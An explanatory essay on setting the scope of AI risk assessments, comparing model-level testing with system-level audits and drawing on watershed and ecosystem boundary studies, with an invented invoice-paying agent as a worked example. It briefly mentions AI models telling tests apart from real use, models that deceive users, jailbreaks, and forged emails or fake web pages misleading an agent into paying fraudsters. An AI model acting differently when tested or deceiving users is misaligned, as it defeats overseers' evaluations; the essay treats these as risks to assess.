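# Accounting for outside influences when setting the scope of AI risk assessments

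## What a risk assessment covers and what it leaves out

An AI risk assessment is a study of what harm an AI system could do, to whom, how likely that harm is and how large it would be. Companies do these assessments before they release or deploy a product, some by choice and some because the law requires it. Outside bodies do them too. Nobody can examine everything that affects how an AI system behaves, so every assessment has a scope, meaning what it examines, what it takes as given and what it leaves out. Many assessments examine only the model, although much of what determines whether harm occurs lies outside it.

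### Models, systems and the words for checking them

A model, the core of a modern AI product, is a very large collection of numbers that developers adjust, by training on data, until it turns an input such as a question into a useful output such as an answer. A model does nothing on its own. An AI system combines a model with the prompts, filters, data, tools and people that make it do a job. The prompts usually include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of whatever the user types. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) explains that, under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that companies can build into many different products, and a company creates a general-purpose AI system when it does so.

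An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps, for example by searching a mailbox, comparing flights and booking one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, treats agents as a heightened risk because they act autonomously, which gives people less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

The terms evaluation, verification, assessment and audit overlap in everyday use, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of models, systems or the organisations that run them. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Assessment is a broader term for work that involves either or both. In an audit, which is more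 formal, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims so that others can trust that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A risk assessment is an assessment that focuses on harm. It often relies on evaluations, and an auditor may later check it.

The risk from a fault in a model depends on where the model is used as well as on how severe the fault is. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) separates the severity of a behaviour from its risk, because risk arises when the behaviour meets real users, sensitive information and an institution's procedures. For example, invented legal citations are a nuisance in a tool for writing crime novels but could lose someone a case in a tool that drafts court filings.

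### One model before and after an update

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot. The update was active for 16 hours and was, xAI said, "independent of the underlying language model". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that it went in at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. xAI responded by removing the old code and restructuring the system around the model. If this account is right, testing the model alone would have given the same results before and after the update.

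xAI had an interest in clearing its model, of course. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend the company had changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". She also thinks it likely that Grok's training and the material it gathers played a part. So the model may well have had a weakness of its own. But on both accounts the change that set off the posts came from outside it.

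Brundage and colleagues point out that two products can use the same saved version of a model and still carry different risks, because their system prompts, filters, tools, memory and monitoring differ. A model with worrying tendencies, such as deceiving users, may also pose little risk under strong controls. They use the term "abstraction error" for examining a part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find a company's flagship chatbot well controlled and never look at an internal tool with much broader permissions. Or a company might protect its public service carefully but its stored model poorly, so that a thief could copy the model and run it without any of the public safeguards.

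The paper's remedy is to audit the whole company, but even this wider scope leaves some things out. It includes companies that develop the most capable AI, but not those that only deploy it. It also excludes slow effects on society, such as people losing skills as they hand analytical work to machines. These are reasonable choices, and the paper states them openly.

### What lies outside the model

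The assessment boundary separates what an assessor examines directly from what the assessor treats as an outside influence. An outside influence is anything beyond the model that changes the chance or size of harm. The four kinds that matter most here are training data and upstream models, tools and services, other agents, and the setting in which people use the system.

Training data is on that list, even though its effects end up inside the model, because the data and any earlier model that a developer started from usually belong to someone else and are seldom open to inspection. Tools and services include the databases a system searches, the outside software it calls and, for many companies, the model itself. Such a model runs on its provider's computers, and the customer uses it over the internet without being able to inspect it. Relying on a provider carries risks that have little to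 do with the quality of the model's answers. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form.

Other agents matter because one agent's choice can change what the next one does, so checking a single path through the system misses part of its behaviour. The setting includes the users, their habits and the rules of their workplace. A diagnostic tool with a known error rate does less harm where doctors question its advice than where they no longer read it closely.

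### How far existing audits look beyond the model

Davis and colleagues examined how far AI auditing covers integration, meaning how connected parts, and the people responsible for them, work together. They began with the Boeing 737 MAX 8, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration, because Boeing updated control software without adequate review and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors. Aerospace has dedicated integration audits, which require independent auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the fault. For example, a fault of the whole aircraft requires a test of the whole aircraft.

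For AI, the team searched six databases in November 2024, added papers from its own collection and screened 4,259 documents. It kept 58 that examined how an AI system's parts fit together or how the system fits its surroundings. Davis and colleagues group these connections by where they occur and give a medical example of each.

| Where parts join | What could go wrong or needs checking | Who usually takes part in the audit |
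|---|---|---|
| Between components of one system | Patient records pass into a diagnostic model, and the transfer introduces formatting errors that change its output | Developers |
| Between a system and its environment | Physicians work a diagnostic tool's recommendations into the way they prioritise patients | Domain experts and end-users |
| Between systems | A commercial language model summarises patient records, and a second system predicts clinical risk from the summaries | Managers and policymakers |

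Of the 58 documents in this literature, 65.5% propose or outline an audit method rather than apply an existing one, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Few of their measures address integration faults. Technical performance appears in 69.0% of the documents, compared with six documents (10.3%) for compatibility (whether connecting parts work with one another), five (8.6%) for completeness (whether a process has all the pieces it needs), and four (6.9%) for oversight (whether someone clearly holds the authority to decide).

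Even authors who mean to look beyond the model tend to end up focusing on it. One team in the collection claimed to audit *systems* that classify skin cancers but reported only how accurate the models were. Connections between systems get the least attention, partly because providers and the companies that build on them rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. Nearly three quarters of the audits took an internal approach, which Davis and colleagues link to the difficulty outsiders have in getting access. Lack of access also limited an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics to a single product, though its auditors thought it as important to understand what they had left out as what they had covered.

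A larger count shows the same pattern. *Measuring What Matters*, a review by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) cited by Davis and colleagues, collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness, privacy and transparency from 257 papers. Of these, 57.3% target the model, 42.6% the model's output and only 3% the full system (a measure can count in more than one category). Most of the full-system measures concern sustainability, such as total energy consumption, rather than whether the system does its job safely, so the share that could measure safety is smaller still. More troubling, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a component to harm that users later experienced.

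These counts have several limitations. The main search behind the larger count covers papers from 2017 to August 2023, and the later review stops in November 2024, so both miss the recent spread of agents. Academic databases also under-represent audits by companies and community groups. The two studies share two authors, Davis and Moon, so they are not fully independent. The counts show where researchers have looked, and neither study measures how much harm arises in the places they passed over.

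### When every part works and the result is still wrong

Neumann and Singh (2026) give one reason to expect harm in those places. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, they use "cascade" for the process in which the parts of an AI system act on one another through their inputs and outputs, so that effects build up. Parts can amplify, dampen or cancel each other's effects.

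Their example is an imaginary chatbot that a company offers its staff for mental health support. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and a company database supplies their recent messages about project deadlines and late-night work. An outside service analyses this material for signs of a mental health crisis and returns a positive result, which triggers a crisis plan. A language model receives the plan and the background and writes a therapeutic reply suited to a crisis. The employee's passing remark about stress ends up as a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

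Every part of this chain could have worked without an obvious malfunction. The database found relevant messages, and the model responded to the situation described in its input. Someone who tested the model alone, with a crisis in the prompt, might well have rated it highly. Auditors of the finished application might catch the unwanted report but would struggle to establish which combination of parts produced it. That matters for fixing the problem and assigning responsibility, because the database, the outside service and the model may each belong to a different organisation that sees only its own part.

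Neumann and Singh give several reasons why such chains are hard to inspect. When something goes wrong, it can be hard to tell which part caused it or whether only the combination did. Publishing a model's weights is of limited help, because the services around it can remain closed. Agents add to the difficulty because they may choose their tools while they work, which leaves no fixed chain to examine beforehand.

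This argument rests on a constructed example and a reading of the audit literature, so it shows that faults of this kind can happen, but not how often. A sceptic could also reply that a thorough test of the finished product would catch the bad outcome, whatever its cause. Neumann and Singh partly grant this, since they accept that application audits detect some cascade effects. They answer that such tests cover the uses developers envisage, and may miss interactions that appear only after other people's systems become involved. This seems right, but an assessor who wants only to know whether a product does harm needs less of this tracing than one who has to fix it.

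### What tests of the model are good for

Model-level tests are still useful. An evaluator can put the same questions to ten models under the same conditions, compare the scores and let someone else repeat the test, which no one can do with ten hospitals. An improvement to a model also carries over to every product built on it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on another's model or system is fully credible only if someone has audited that model or system too.

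Tests of the system around a model also miss some of the information needed to assess risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives the example of jailbreaks, which are inputs that people craft to get around a model's safeguards. An audit of the surrounding system can establish whether the company would detect and contain a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Without that rate, nobody knows how much the outer controls need to handle.

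A test of the model alone cannot replace a judgement about the whole system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) reaches this conclusion about robustness, the ability to keep working under difficult conditions, because failures may start in the data, the software around the model, the controls on its output or the way people deploy it. One practitioner told the researchers that failures are "rarely isolated to the model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which weakens the evidence from any artificial set-up.

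Better reporting would help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that once a system has tools and memory, its results may depend heavily on how testers configure it. It asks evaluators to record the version, the environment, the task, how they elicited the behaviour, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect their observations to a real risk. Much of the difficulty lies in those assumptions. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, holds that an evaluation has to consider the path from the model to the harm, including who has access to the model and what platform it is built into.

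It would be sensible to test the model for general faults first and then examine the application in its context, which is roughly what *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* proposes. The assessor would still have to decide how much of the context to include, because the context, unlike the model, has no clear boundary.

### Watersheds and pollution limits

People who manage rivers face a similar difficulty. A town at the mouth of a river may treat its own sewage perfectly and still have a dirty bay, because rain washes fertiliser off farms far upstream, perhaps in another state. Those farms are part of the bay's watershed, which is all the land that drains into it. Their fertiliser adds to the bay's load, which is the amount of a pollutant that reaches the water in a given time.

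The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* divides the sources of that load into point and nonpoint sources. Point sources are those that need a federal discharge permit, such as sewage treatment works, some storm drains and large animal feeding operations. Each generally has a known outlet and an owner. Nonpoint sources are all others, including runoff from fields and natural sources. In an AI risk assessment, a software supplier under contract somewhat resembles a point source, and the habits of thousands of users resemble a nonpoint source.

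A total maximum daily load, or TMDL, is the largest amount of a pollutant that a body of water can receive and still meet its quality standards. Regulators choose the pollutant, estimate how much the water can receive and how much arrives from all sources, and work out the necessary cut. They then divide the permitted amount among the sources, leaving a margin of safety for uncertainty. The law does not fix the scale, so a plan may cover a single lake or several watersheds.

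This method is attractive for AI because it starts from the thing people want to protect and works back to every source that affects it, including sources the assessor can't control. A test of a model starts from one source and may never reach the thing at risk. One important limit of the comparison, which follows from Neumann and Singh's argument, is that two parts of an AI system may cancel each other's effects or make them worse, so their effects can't always be added together like pounds of nitrogen from two farms.

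EPA's *Chesapeake Bay Total Maximum Daily Load for Nitrogen, Phosphorus and Sediment* (2010) applies the method to a watershed of 64,000 square miles, which includes the District of Columbia and large parts of Delaware, Maryland, New York, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia. It limits the amount entering the bay from the watershed each year to 6.45 billion pounds of sediment, 185.9 million pounds of nitrogen and 12.5 million pounds of phosphorus, because too much of these pollutants uses up oxygen, blocks light and smothers life on the bottom. The plan divides those limits among the states, the District and the major river basins, and it set a 2025 deadline for having all the necessary control measures in place.

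## Choosing the boundary from the harm

The planners who set the Chesapeake limits could mark their area on a map, because a ridge separates the rain that drains towards the bay from the rain that drains away from it. Most natural systems have no such line. A forest thins into scrub, animals wander in and out, and dust and rain arrive from elsewhere. Ecologists still have to decide where a study stops, and their attempts suggest starting an AI risk assessment by choosing the harm, then using it to set the boundary.

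### Where an ecosystem ends

Likens, Bormann and Johnson (1981), in *Interactions Between Major Biogeochemical Cycles in Terrestrial Ecosystems*, concede that researchers usually set the edge of a forest or grassland for their own convenience, whether or not it encloses something that works as a unit. Even a stream's edges are uncertain, because its invertebrates can live many metres below the bed or beyond the banks, under what looks like dry land.

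In *Communities and Ecosystems*, the ecologist Newman lists twelve ways ecologists use the word "ecosystem", most of which come with no rule for finding the boundary. He suspects that most ecologists don't care, and he thinks theoretical work can manage without such a rule. In applied work, however, someone may have to justify the boundary. A property developer, for example, might argue that her land lies outside the ecosystem that a conservation plan protects. A software supplier could similarly argue that its product lies outside the scope of a customer's risk assessment.

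Widening the boundary doesn't solve the problem. Likens and colleagues explain that a small area is easier to measure, but a lot of material crosses its edge. Almost nothing crosses the edge of the whole planet, but the errors in measuring what happens inside it may be too great for anyone to understand the system. An AI assessor who tried to include everything would face the same trade-off, with fewer unknowns at the boundary and more inside it.

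### The small watersheds at Hubbard Brook

In 1963 Gene Likens, Herbert Bormann and two colleagues began studying how water and nutrients move through the Hubbard Brook Experimental Forest in the White Mountains of New Hampshire. They chose small watersheds as their units. Water carries much of what enters and leaves a wet forest, so a line along the ridges gave them a boundary that had some physical meaning and that they could measure across.

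The rock underneath also had to be nearly watertight. Green and Campbell, who edited a chapter on the forest's water, explain that water can then leave only in the stream or into the air, through evaporation and the leaves of plants. Loss to the air is hard to measure directly, so researchers measure the rain and snow and subtract the flow of the stream, measured at a small notched dam. According to Hubbard Brook's *Go With the Flow Slideshow*, about 60% of the water leaves in the stream and 40% goes into the air.

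The same subtraction works for nutrients. The concentration of calcium in the rain multiplied by the volume of rain gives the amount that arrives, and the equivalent sum for the stream gives the amount that leaves:

net gain or loss = amount arriving in rain and snow − amount leaving in the stream

If more calcium leaves a watershed than arrives, the difference must have come from inside it, largely from rock as it breaks down. Researchers could also change one watershed and compare it with its neighbour. *Effects of Forest Cutting and Herbicide Treatment on Nutrient Budgets* reports that in 1967–68, after a team had cleared the trees from one watershed, it had a net loss of about 90 kilograms of calcium and 36 kilograms of potassium per hectare, compared with 9.2 and 1.6 kilograms in the undisturbed one next to it. Likens writes in *The watershed-ecosystem approach* that a neighbouring watershed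 isn't a strict experimental control, though it gives an essential point of reference.

Likens and colleagues criticize many studies for assuming that plants take up and release equal amounts of nutrients over a year, a balance that is probably rare in landscapes that people have disturbed. A growing forest stores nutrients in its wood, so comparing nutrients in rain and stream water gives the wrong answer unless the study also accounts for that storage. Animals also move material, and Likens mentions moose, which carry calcium and phosphorus up to the ridge tops in their antlers.

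The method's best-known result came from measuring the inputs. The US Forest Service had set up the forest in 1955 to study how forestry affects streams. The new team also analysed the rain, and in June 1963 it found that the rain was strongly acid. Each whole step down the pH scale, which measures acidity, means ten times more acid. Driscoll and Fakharaei, editors of a chapter on acid deposition at Hubbard Brook, report pH values of 4.0 to 4.3 in 1964–65, 8 to 16 times as acid as the natural background of about 5.2.

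In Cary Institute's *Acid Rain*, Likens recalls that at first "we didn't know the cause or extent" of the problem. Later work traced it to the burning of coal and oil, including in power plants as far away as southern Michigan. Driscoll and Fakharaei call the area that supplies a place's air pollution its airshed, which can extend for many hundreds of kilometres. Much of the evidence linking emissions to acid rain is a correlation between national emissions and the chemistry of the rain. The correlation is persuasive because the rain became less acidic as emissions fell, and by 2016–17 its pH averaged 5.1.

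So measurement at the boundary revealed an outside influence years before anyone knew where it came from, but could not identify the source on its own. The ridge line worked as a boundary for studying the water but not the air, which had to be studied over a far larger area.

### Matching the boundary to the process

Post, Doyle and colleagues (2007) generalize this point in *The problem of boundaries in defining ecosystems*. Most processes in an ecosystem depend on scale, so the choice of boundary affects which questions a study can validly answer. Researchers should therefore fit the boundary to the process or question under study and state their choice plainly. Choosing a boundary is hardest when the species present, the resources they live on and the physical edge don't coincide.

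The period a study covers matters as much as the area. After snowmelt, a pulse of acid may pass through a stream in hours or days. The long decline in the acidity of the rain was so gradual that, according to Likens, it took 18 years of continuous measurement to detect statistically. A study of a single spring could have described the pulse very well but would have provided no useful information about the decline.

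Kolasa (2014), in *Ecological boundaries*, thinks this order is wrong and that researchers should identify the thing they are studying before they look for its boundary. He says the parts of a real unit, such as an ant colony, interact more with one another than with the parts of other units, and the boundary lies where those interactions decrease. Researchers who start with the boundary may pick a conspicuous barrier that is unimportant at the scale of the study. Kolasa accepts that an arbitrary boundary can be right, but says there is little assurance that it will be.

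The two views conflict less for an AI risk assessor than for an ecologist. The assessor can choose the boundary to fit a question about the harm, as Post and colleagues want, and Kolasa's test is a good way to check that boundary. If a component outside the boundary exchanges messages with components inside it thousands of times a day, it probably belongs inside, or at least needs close attention.

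Effects can cross even a natural boundary as visible as the edge of a pond. WashU's *Fish in ponds benefit flowering plants* (2005) describes a study by Knight and colleagues, who compared plants beside ponds with and without fish. Fish eat young dragonflies, so fewer adult dragonflies fly around those ponds. Adult dragonflies eat pollinating insects and scare others away. Plants near the fish therefore got more visits from pollinators, and a shortage of pollen limited their reproduction less. A second plant species gave similar results. A botanist who surveyed only the land would have found dragonflies and poorly pollinated flowers near some ponds, but would have had no reason to check whether those ponds had fish.

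As a student, Likens traced material across the same kind of edge. He released radioactive iodine into the depths of a Wisconsin lake whose layers never fully mix, and later found it on the shore and in the surrounding land. Midges had carried it there when they emerged from the water and flew off. A tracer like this gives stronger evidence than a comparison between places because the researcher knows exactly where it started. An AI assessor can similarly put a harmless, marked document into a system and see where its contents turn up.

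### O'Neill's objection

O'Neill (2001), in *Is It Time to Bury the Ecosystem Concept?*, makes the deeper objection that an ecosystem is "a specific way of looking at nature" that ecologists bring with them, not something they discover there. The concept draws attention to some things at the expense of others. Ecologists admit that animals, energy and materials cross an ecosystem's boundary, but they assume that everything needed to explain its behaviour happens inside.

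He thinks this assumption fails most clearly when a system has to recover from damage. A plot of forest in the middle of a larger forest behaves differently from the same plot alone, because plants and animals can move in from the surroundings. Similarly, if something kills the fish in the stretch of river above a small dam, others can't swim up to replace them. An ecologist who had examined only that stretch beforehand would have called it healthy, because its internal workings were intact.

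O'Neill answers the question in his title with "probably not", and he would keep boundaries. He proposes widening the system to include the places from which the necessary species could return before the next disturbance. The right area therefore depends on how often disturbances come. If they are frequent, only nearby populations can recolonize it in time.

If O'Neill is right, an assessor has to defend a boundary by showing that it includes what matters for a stated purpose, not by saying that the system ends there. A finding that a system is safe also depends on outside influences continuing to behave as they did during the assessment. The assessor also has to trace the outside influences that help a system recover from mistakes, which are easy to forget in a risk assessment, as well as those that cause mistakes.

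The objection is weaker against the work at Hubbard Brook, where the researchers did not assume the system was closed and measured what crossed its boundary. Newman says that, on one view, ecosystems are "useful fictions", and does not mean this as a criticism. But a nutrient balance like Hubbard Brook's would not have revealed the problem above O'Neill's dam, because the missing fish would not have affected the calcium until after the disaster.

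### From the endpoint outwards

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, Boyd and colleagues (2019) called the equivalent mistake a "framing trap", in which developers fail to model the whole system in which they want a social standard, such as fairness, to hold. For example, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may be fair by some statistical measure, but the outcome in court also depends on what judges do with its scores. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed evaluating three layers: what a model can do, how people interact with it, and its effects on wider society. The work on integration and cascades by Davis and colleagues and by Neumann and Singh addresses the same mistake.

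These accounts are good at showing that a frame is too narrow, but they are less helpful for deciding where to stop widening it, since society has no clear boundary either. The assessor can decide by starting from the harm. The first step is to name an endpoint, which is the specific harm to a specific thing of value that the assessment will measure. The assessor then works backwards to what could cause that harm and what could affect each of those causes. The boundary goes where the influences that cross it are few enough to examine one by one, or pass through a point where someone can measure them. It must also include anything the law requires the assessor to cover.

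The company in this example is invented, and its figures are illustrative. It uses an agent to pay its suppliers, handling 10,000 invoices a month. The agent uses a hosted model, which runs on the model provider's computers. It reads suppliers' emails, looks things up on the web and exchanges messages with some suppliers' agents. It also uses an outside verification service to check whether a bank account belongs to the supplier named on an invoice.

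The endpoint is money paid to the wrong account, and the company has set a limit of 8 wrong payments a month, or one in every 1,250 invoices. A payment counts as wrong if it goes to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier the company owes. Overpaying the right supplier is a different harm. "The agent behaves reliably" wouldn't work as an endpoint because it doesn't specify what to count.

An assessor can work backwards from the harm. Money can go to the wrong account only if the payment instruction contains the wrong account details. The agent takes those details from the invoice or from the company's record of its suppliers. The record changes when the agent accepts a request to update a supplier's bank details. That decision depends on the request, what the agent finds on the web, the verification service's answer and how the model interprets all of this.

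A sensible boundary would include the company's prompts, its supplier record, the step that releases payments and the staff who handle doubtful cases. Five kinds of outside influence would cross this boundary.

| Outside influence | How it could lead to a wrong payment | What the company can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | It misreads an account number or accepts a false request | Its replies, but not how it produced them |
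| Supplier emails | A fraudster poses as a supplier and asks for a change of bank details | How many such requests arrive, and how many later prove false |
| Web lookups | A fake page gives a fraudster's contact details | Which pages the agent opened and what they contained |
| Verification service | It approves an account that belongs to someone else | Its answers for accounts whose owners the company already knows |
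| Suppliers' own agents | One of them passes on a forged or mistaken account number | The messages, but not the instructions behind them |

The company still has to check for ways that wrong details could get into the record without passing any of the points in the table. For example, a staff member might be able to change the record by hand after a phone call from someone who claims to be a supplier. The company could bring these calls inside the boundary and examine them, or require every change to go through the same logged step. Until it does one or the other, a count of what crosses the boundary will be incomplete.

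The subtraction used at Hubbard Brook works because calcium is neither created nor destroyed on its way through a forest. The company can do the same with its 10,000 invoices, since each should end up paid, held or rejected, and a shortfall means that some are missing. It can't do this with deception, because one forged email may do nothing or may divert every later payment to a large supplier. The table therefore lists the crossings without showing their relative importance, which has to be assessed separately.

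The assessor also has to choose a period. The limit is monthly, but false bank details could stay in the record until the supplier next sends an invoice, and the company might learn of the mistake only when the real supplier asks where its money is. An assessment that stopped at the end of the month would undercount the losses. The supplier's complaint is the kind of helpful outside influence O'Neill had in mind, because it stops the next payment from going to the false account. If suppliers used agents to chase late payments, and those agents overlooked missing ones, the company's losses would grow even though its own system looked the same.

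### Boundaries by ownership, contract or convenience

It would be easier for the company to examine only what it owns, because nobody could refuse it access. Its assessors might then find the prompts, the supplier record and the payment step all in good order. But they would miss forged emails, fake web pages and mistaken approvals by the verification service, which all originate outside the company. They might also spend time on things the company owns that don't affect where the money goes, such as the software that formats its monthly reports.

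A boundary drawn by contract reaches further. It includes the model provider and the verification service, and the contracts may entitle the company to information or to compensation if something goes wrong. But it leaves out fraudsters, who have no contract with the company. An agreement with a supplier may cover prices and delivery dates in detail but not the agent that sends the invoices. The verification service may rely on data from another firm with which the company has no agreement. Compensation is useful, but it arrives after a wrong payment and doesn't reduce the number of wrong payments.

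Many assessors probably set the boundary around whatever is easiest to test, without consciously deciding to. For the invoice agent, they would give the model sample invoices and check whether it copies the account numbers correctly. This test is easy to run and repeat, and a model that failed it would be unfit for the job. Passing is much less informative, because an agent can correctly copy a fraudster's account number.

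A test of 1,000 invoices is also too small to show that the rate of wrong payments is below the limit, even if the samples represent the real work perfectly and the errors are independent. If the true rate were exactly at the limit of 0.08%, the chance of seeing no wrong payments in the test would be 0.9992 to the power of 1,000, or about 45%. At double the limit, it would still be about 20%. The company would need roughly 3,700 invoices without a wrong payment to be 95% confident that the rate was below the limit. Real fraud also tends to come in bursts aimed at particular suppliers, which a sample of ordinary invoices would not reproduce.

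A weakness of starting from the endpoint is that it identifies only the causes of harms that someone thought to name. An agent that refused to pay anybody would make no wrong payments, but it would soon ruin the company's relations with its suppliers. Late payment and leaked bank details are separate endpoints, and tracing their causes might put the boundary somewhere else. The method suits a company that knows what its system is for, but it works less well for the developer of a general-purpose model, which can't list in advance all the ways customers will use it.

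Even such a company would benefit from recording more of what crosses the boundary than its chosen endpoint requires. The Hubbard Brook team could recognise acid rain because they were already analysing what fell on the forest when nobody there knew what was making the rain acidic.

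## Mapping and ranking outside influences

The invoice company found its five outside influences by working backwards from a wrong payment. An assessor who does this carefully can still miss a large source, as the managers of the Chesapeake Bay once did. Even a complete list doesn't show whether emails need more time than web pages.

### Nitrogen from the air

In 1987 reducing nutrients was an important goal of the Chesapeake Bay Program, the partnership that coordinates the bay's clean-up. Few people then recognised how much nitrogen came from the air, according to the US Geological Survey's history, *Atmospheric nitrogen deposition in the Chesapeake Bay watershed*. A 1991 study by Fisher and Oppenheimer and later work estimated that the air supplied between a quarter and more than a third of the bay's nitrogen load. The program's models included nitrogen from the air from 1992.

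Most of this nitrogen leaves power stations, industrial boilers and engines as nitrogen oxides. About a third starts as ammonia, mainly from manure and fertiliser. EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL* (2010) estimates that 6 to 8% of the bay's total nitrogen load falls directly onto its tidal water, while another 25 to 28% falls on land and then washes into the bay. So most of the airborne nitrogen arrives in streams, mixed with nitrogen from fields. Someone who sampled the streams and knew about the farms could easily have blamed the farms for all the nitrogen in them.

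Leaving out one source therefore distorts the figures for the others. It can also hide a good way to make progress. Chesapeake Quarterly's *What Comes Up Must Come Down...Somewhere* reports an estimate by Gary Shenk, a modeller for the program, that the bay's nitrogen load had fallen by 20% since 1985 and that 46% of the fall came from cleaner air. The law behind that improvement was mainly meant to protect human health. Shenk's figure comes from a model, and USGS notes that later studies differ on how much cleaner air contributed, partly because some represent the movement of nitrogen from land to tidal water more fully than others. The bay's pollution plan still relies on cleaner air. EPA's *Air Pollution in the Chesapeake Bay Watershed* explains that without the expected cuts in emissions, other sources would have to cut more.

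### Each pathway has its own boundary

The area whose air affects the bay is much larger than the area that drains into it. EPA estimates that the airshed for nitrogen oxides covers about 570,000 square miles, nine times the size of the watershed. Close to half of the nitrate that falls on the bay comes from the states that share the watershed and the District of Columbia. Another quarter comes from the rest of the airshed, and the last quarter from farther away.

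Extending the boundary to the edge of the airshed wouldn't solve this. Exhaust fumes from a town in southern Ohio may reach the Chesapeake while its sewage drains to the Gulf of Mexico, so the town belongs on the map for air pollution but not for sewage.

An airshed also has no ridge line to mark its edge, so Dennis and Mathur (2001), in *Airshed Domains for Modeling Atmospheric Deposition of Oxidized and Reduced Nitrogen*, devised a rule for drawing one. They used a computer model to estimate where emissions from each region of eastern North America would land. For each region, they drew a line around the places that received the most, enclosing about 65% of the region's total deposition. If the enclosed area covered a large part of the watershed they were studying, they counted the region as part of that watershed's airshed.

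For the Neuse River and Pamlico Sound in North Carolina, this rule gave an airshed 25 times the drainage area for nitrogen oxides and 15 times for ammonia, which doesn't travel as far. Even these areas accounted for only 63% of the nitrogen oxides and 60% of the ammonia that landed. Estimates of an airshed's size also vary. EPA's *Airsheds* gives the Chesapeake an airshed of 1,081,600 square kilometres. The figure of 570,000 square miles (about 1,476,000 square kilometres) is over a third larger, although each area accounts for about three quarters of the nitrogen oxides that reach the bay.

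Dennis and Mathur's rule depends only on how efficiently any emissions from a place would reach the water, not on how much the place emits now. An AI assessor should likewise include every channel that could carry a false account number to the payment step, even if no fraudster has used it yet.

The invoice agent's pathways differ from one another as much as the bay's do. Anyone can email it. Only a few firms may supply data to the verification service, but the company might not know who they are. The assessor therefore has to trace each pathway separately, and some sources will appear on more than one. For example, a fake web page could mislead the agent directly or mislead a firm that sells business records to the verification service. In the second case, the false details would reach the agent as an answer from a service that the company trusts.

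The map should include some sources that nobody can do much about. Linker, Dennis and colleagues (2013) report in *Computing Atmospheric Nutrient Loads to the Chesapeake Bay Watershed and Tidal Waters* that the ocean supplies about a quarter of the bay's nitrogen. The pollution plan sets no figure for this load because it is mostly uncontrollable, but the modellers still account for it at the mouth of the bay. If they left it out, they would overestimate how clean the water can become.

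### Inventories for AI systems

An assessor can start the map from the several kinds of inventory that developers already have. The most established is the software bill of materials, which lists the software components in a product. A company can use it to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects any software it runs.

Similar lists now exist for models. Sheh and Geappen (2025) explain in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* that SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for these lists, have added fields for a model's training data, origin, licence and integrity. The formats focus less on performance and intended use. Developers describe those in a model card, which Sheh and Geappen compare to a nutrition label. A British project, TAIBOM, is meant to cover the whole chain from training data to results, but when they wrote, it dealt only with a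 single neural network.

Sheh and Geappen propose a broader scheme that includes the sources and services a system uses while running. They divide the supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and list the people or organisations that create, host, assemble and use each. "Data" includes documents and websites that an agent reads as it works. In the invoice example, a supplier who emails an invoice and a fraudster who emails a false one are both data creators.

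The main example is a hospital buying a chatbot to advise its doctors. The chatbot might normally use a specialised medical model but switch silently to a general one whenever the first is unavailable. If the hospital asked only for the name of the model, it might never learn about the second. Once it knows, it can forbid the silent switch and require a clear notice instead.

A buyer with little AI expertise can use the scheme to find out whom to ask. It doesn't estimate how often anything goes wrong, and Sheh and Geappen leave testing its usefulness to future work. It also covers only what contributes to an output, not what people do with the output afterwards. Sheh and Geappen accept that a buyer has to stop tracing influences at some point, just as someone who wants organic ice cream doesn't personally trace the pesticide on the hay that fed the cow.

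*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) addresses a different gap by recording what an agent may do: which tools it can use and with what permissions, what it stores, which other agents it deals with, which actions need a person's approval, and what goes into its logs. The invoice company needs this record because a list of the agent's software would not show whether the agent can change a supplier's bank details without approval.

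Dutta and Moharir compared the formats on 16 capabilities. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, against 1 for software bills of materials and 1.5 and 2 for two kinds of AI bill of materials. The gap mostly reflects the choice of capabilities, because AgentRiskBOM fully covers 13 of them that the other formats don't cover at all. A more useful finding is that they could fill in the inventory for 13 real open-source agents, and that most of these agents kept too few records for anyone to reconstruct an incident reliably.

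| Inventory | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | Software components, licences and known flaws | How the model behaves and what an agent may do |
| AI bill of materials | A model's origin, training data and licence | Tools, permissions and approvals |
| Model card | Performance and intended use | Most of what surrounds the model |
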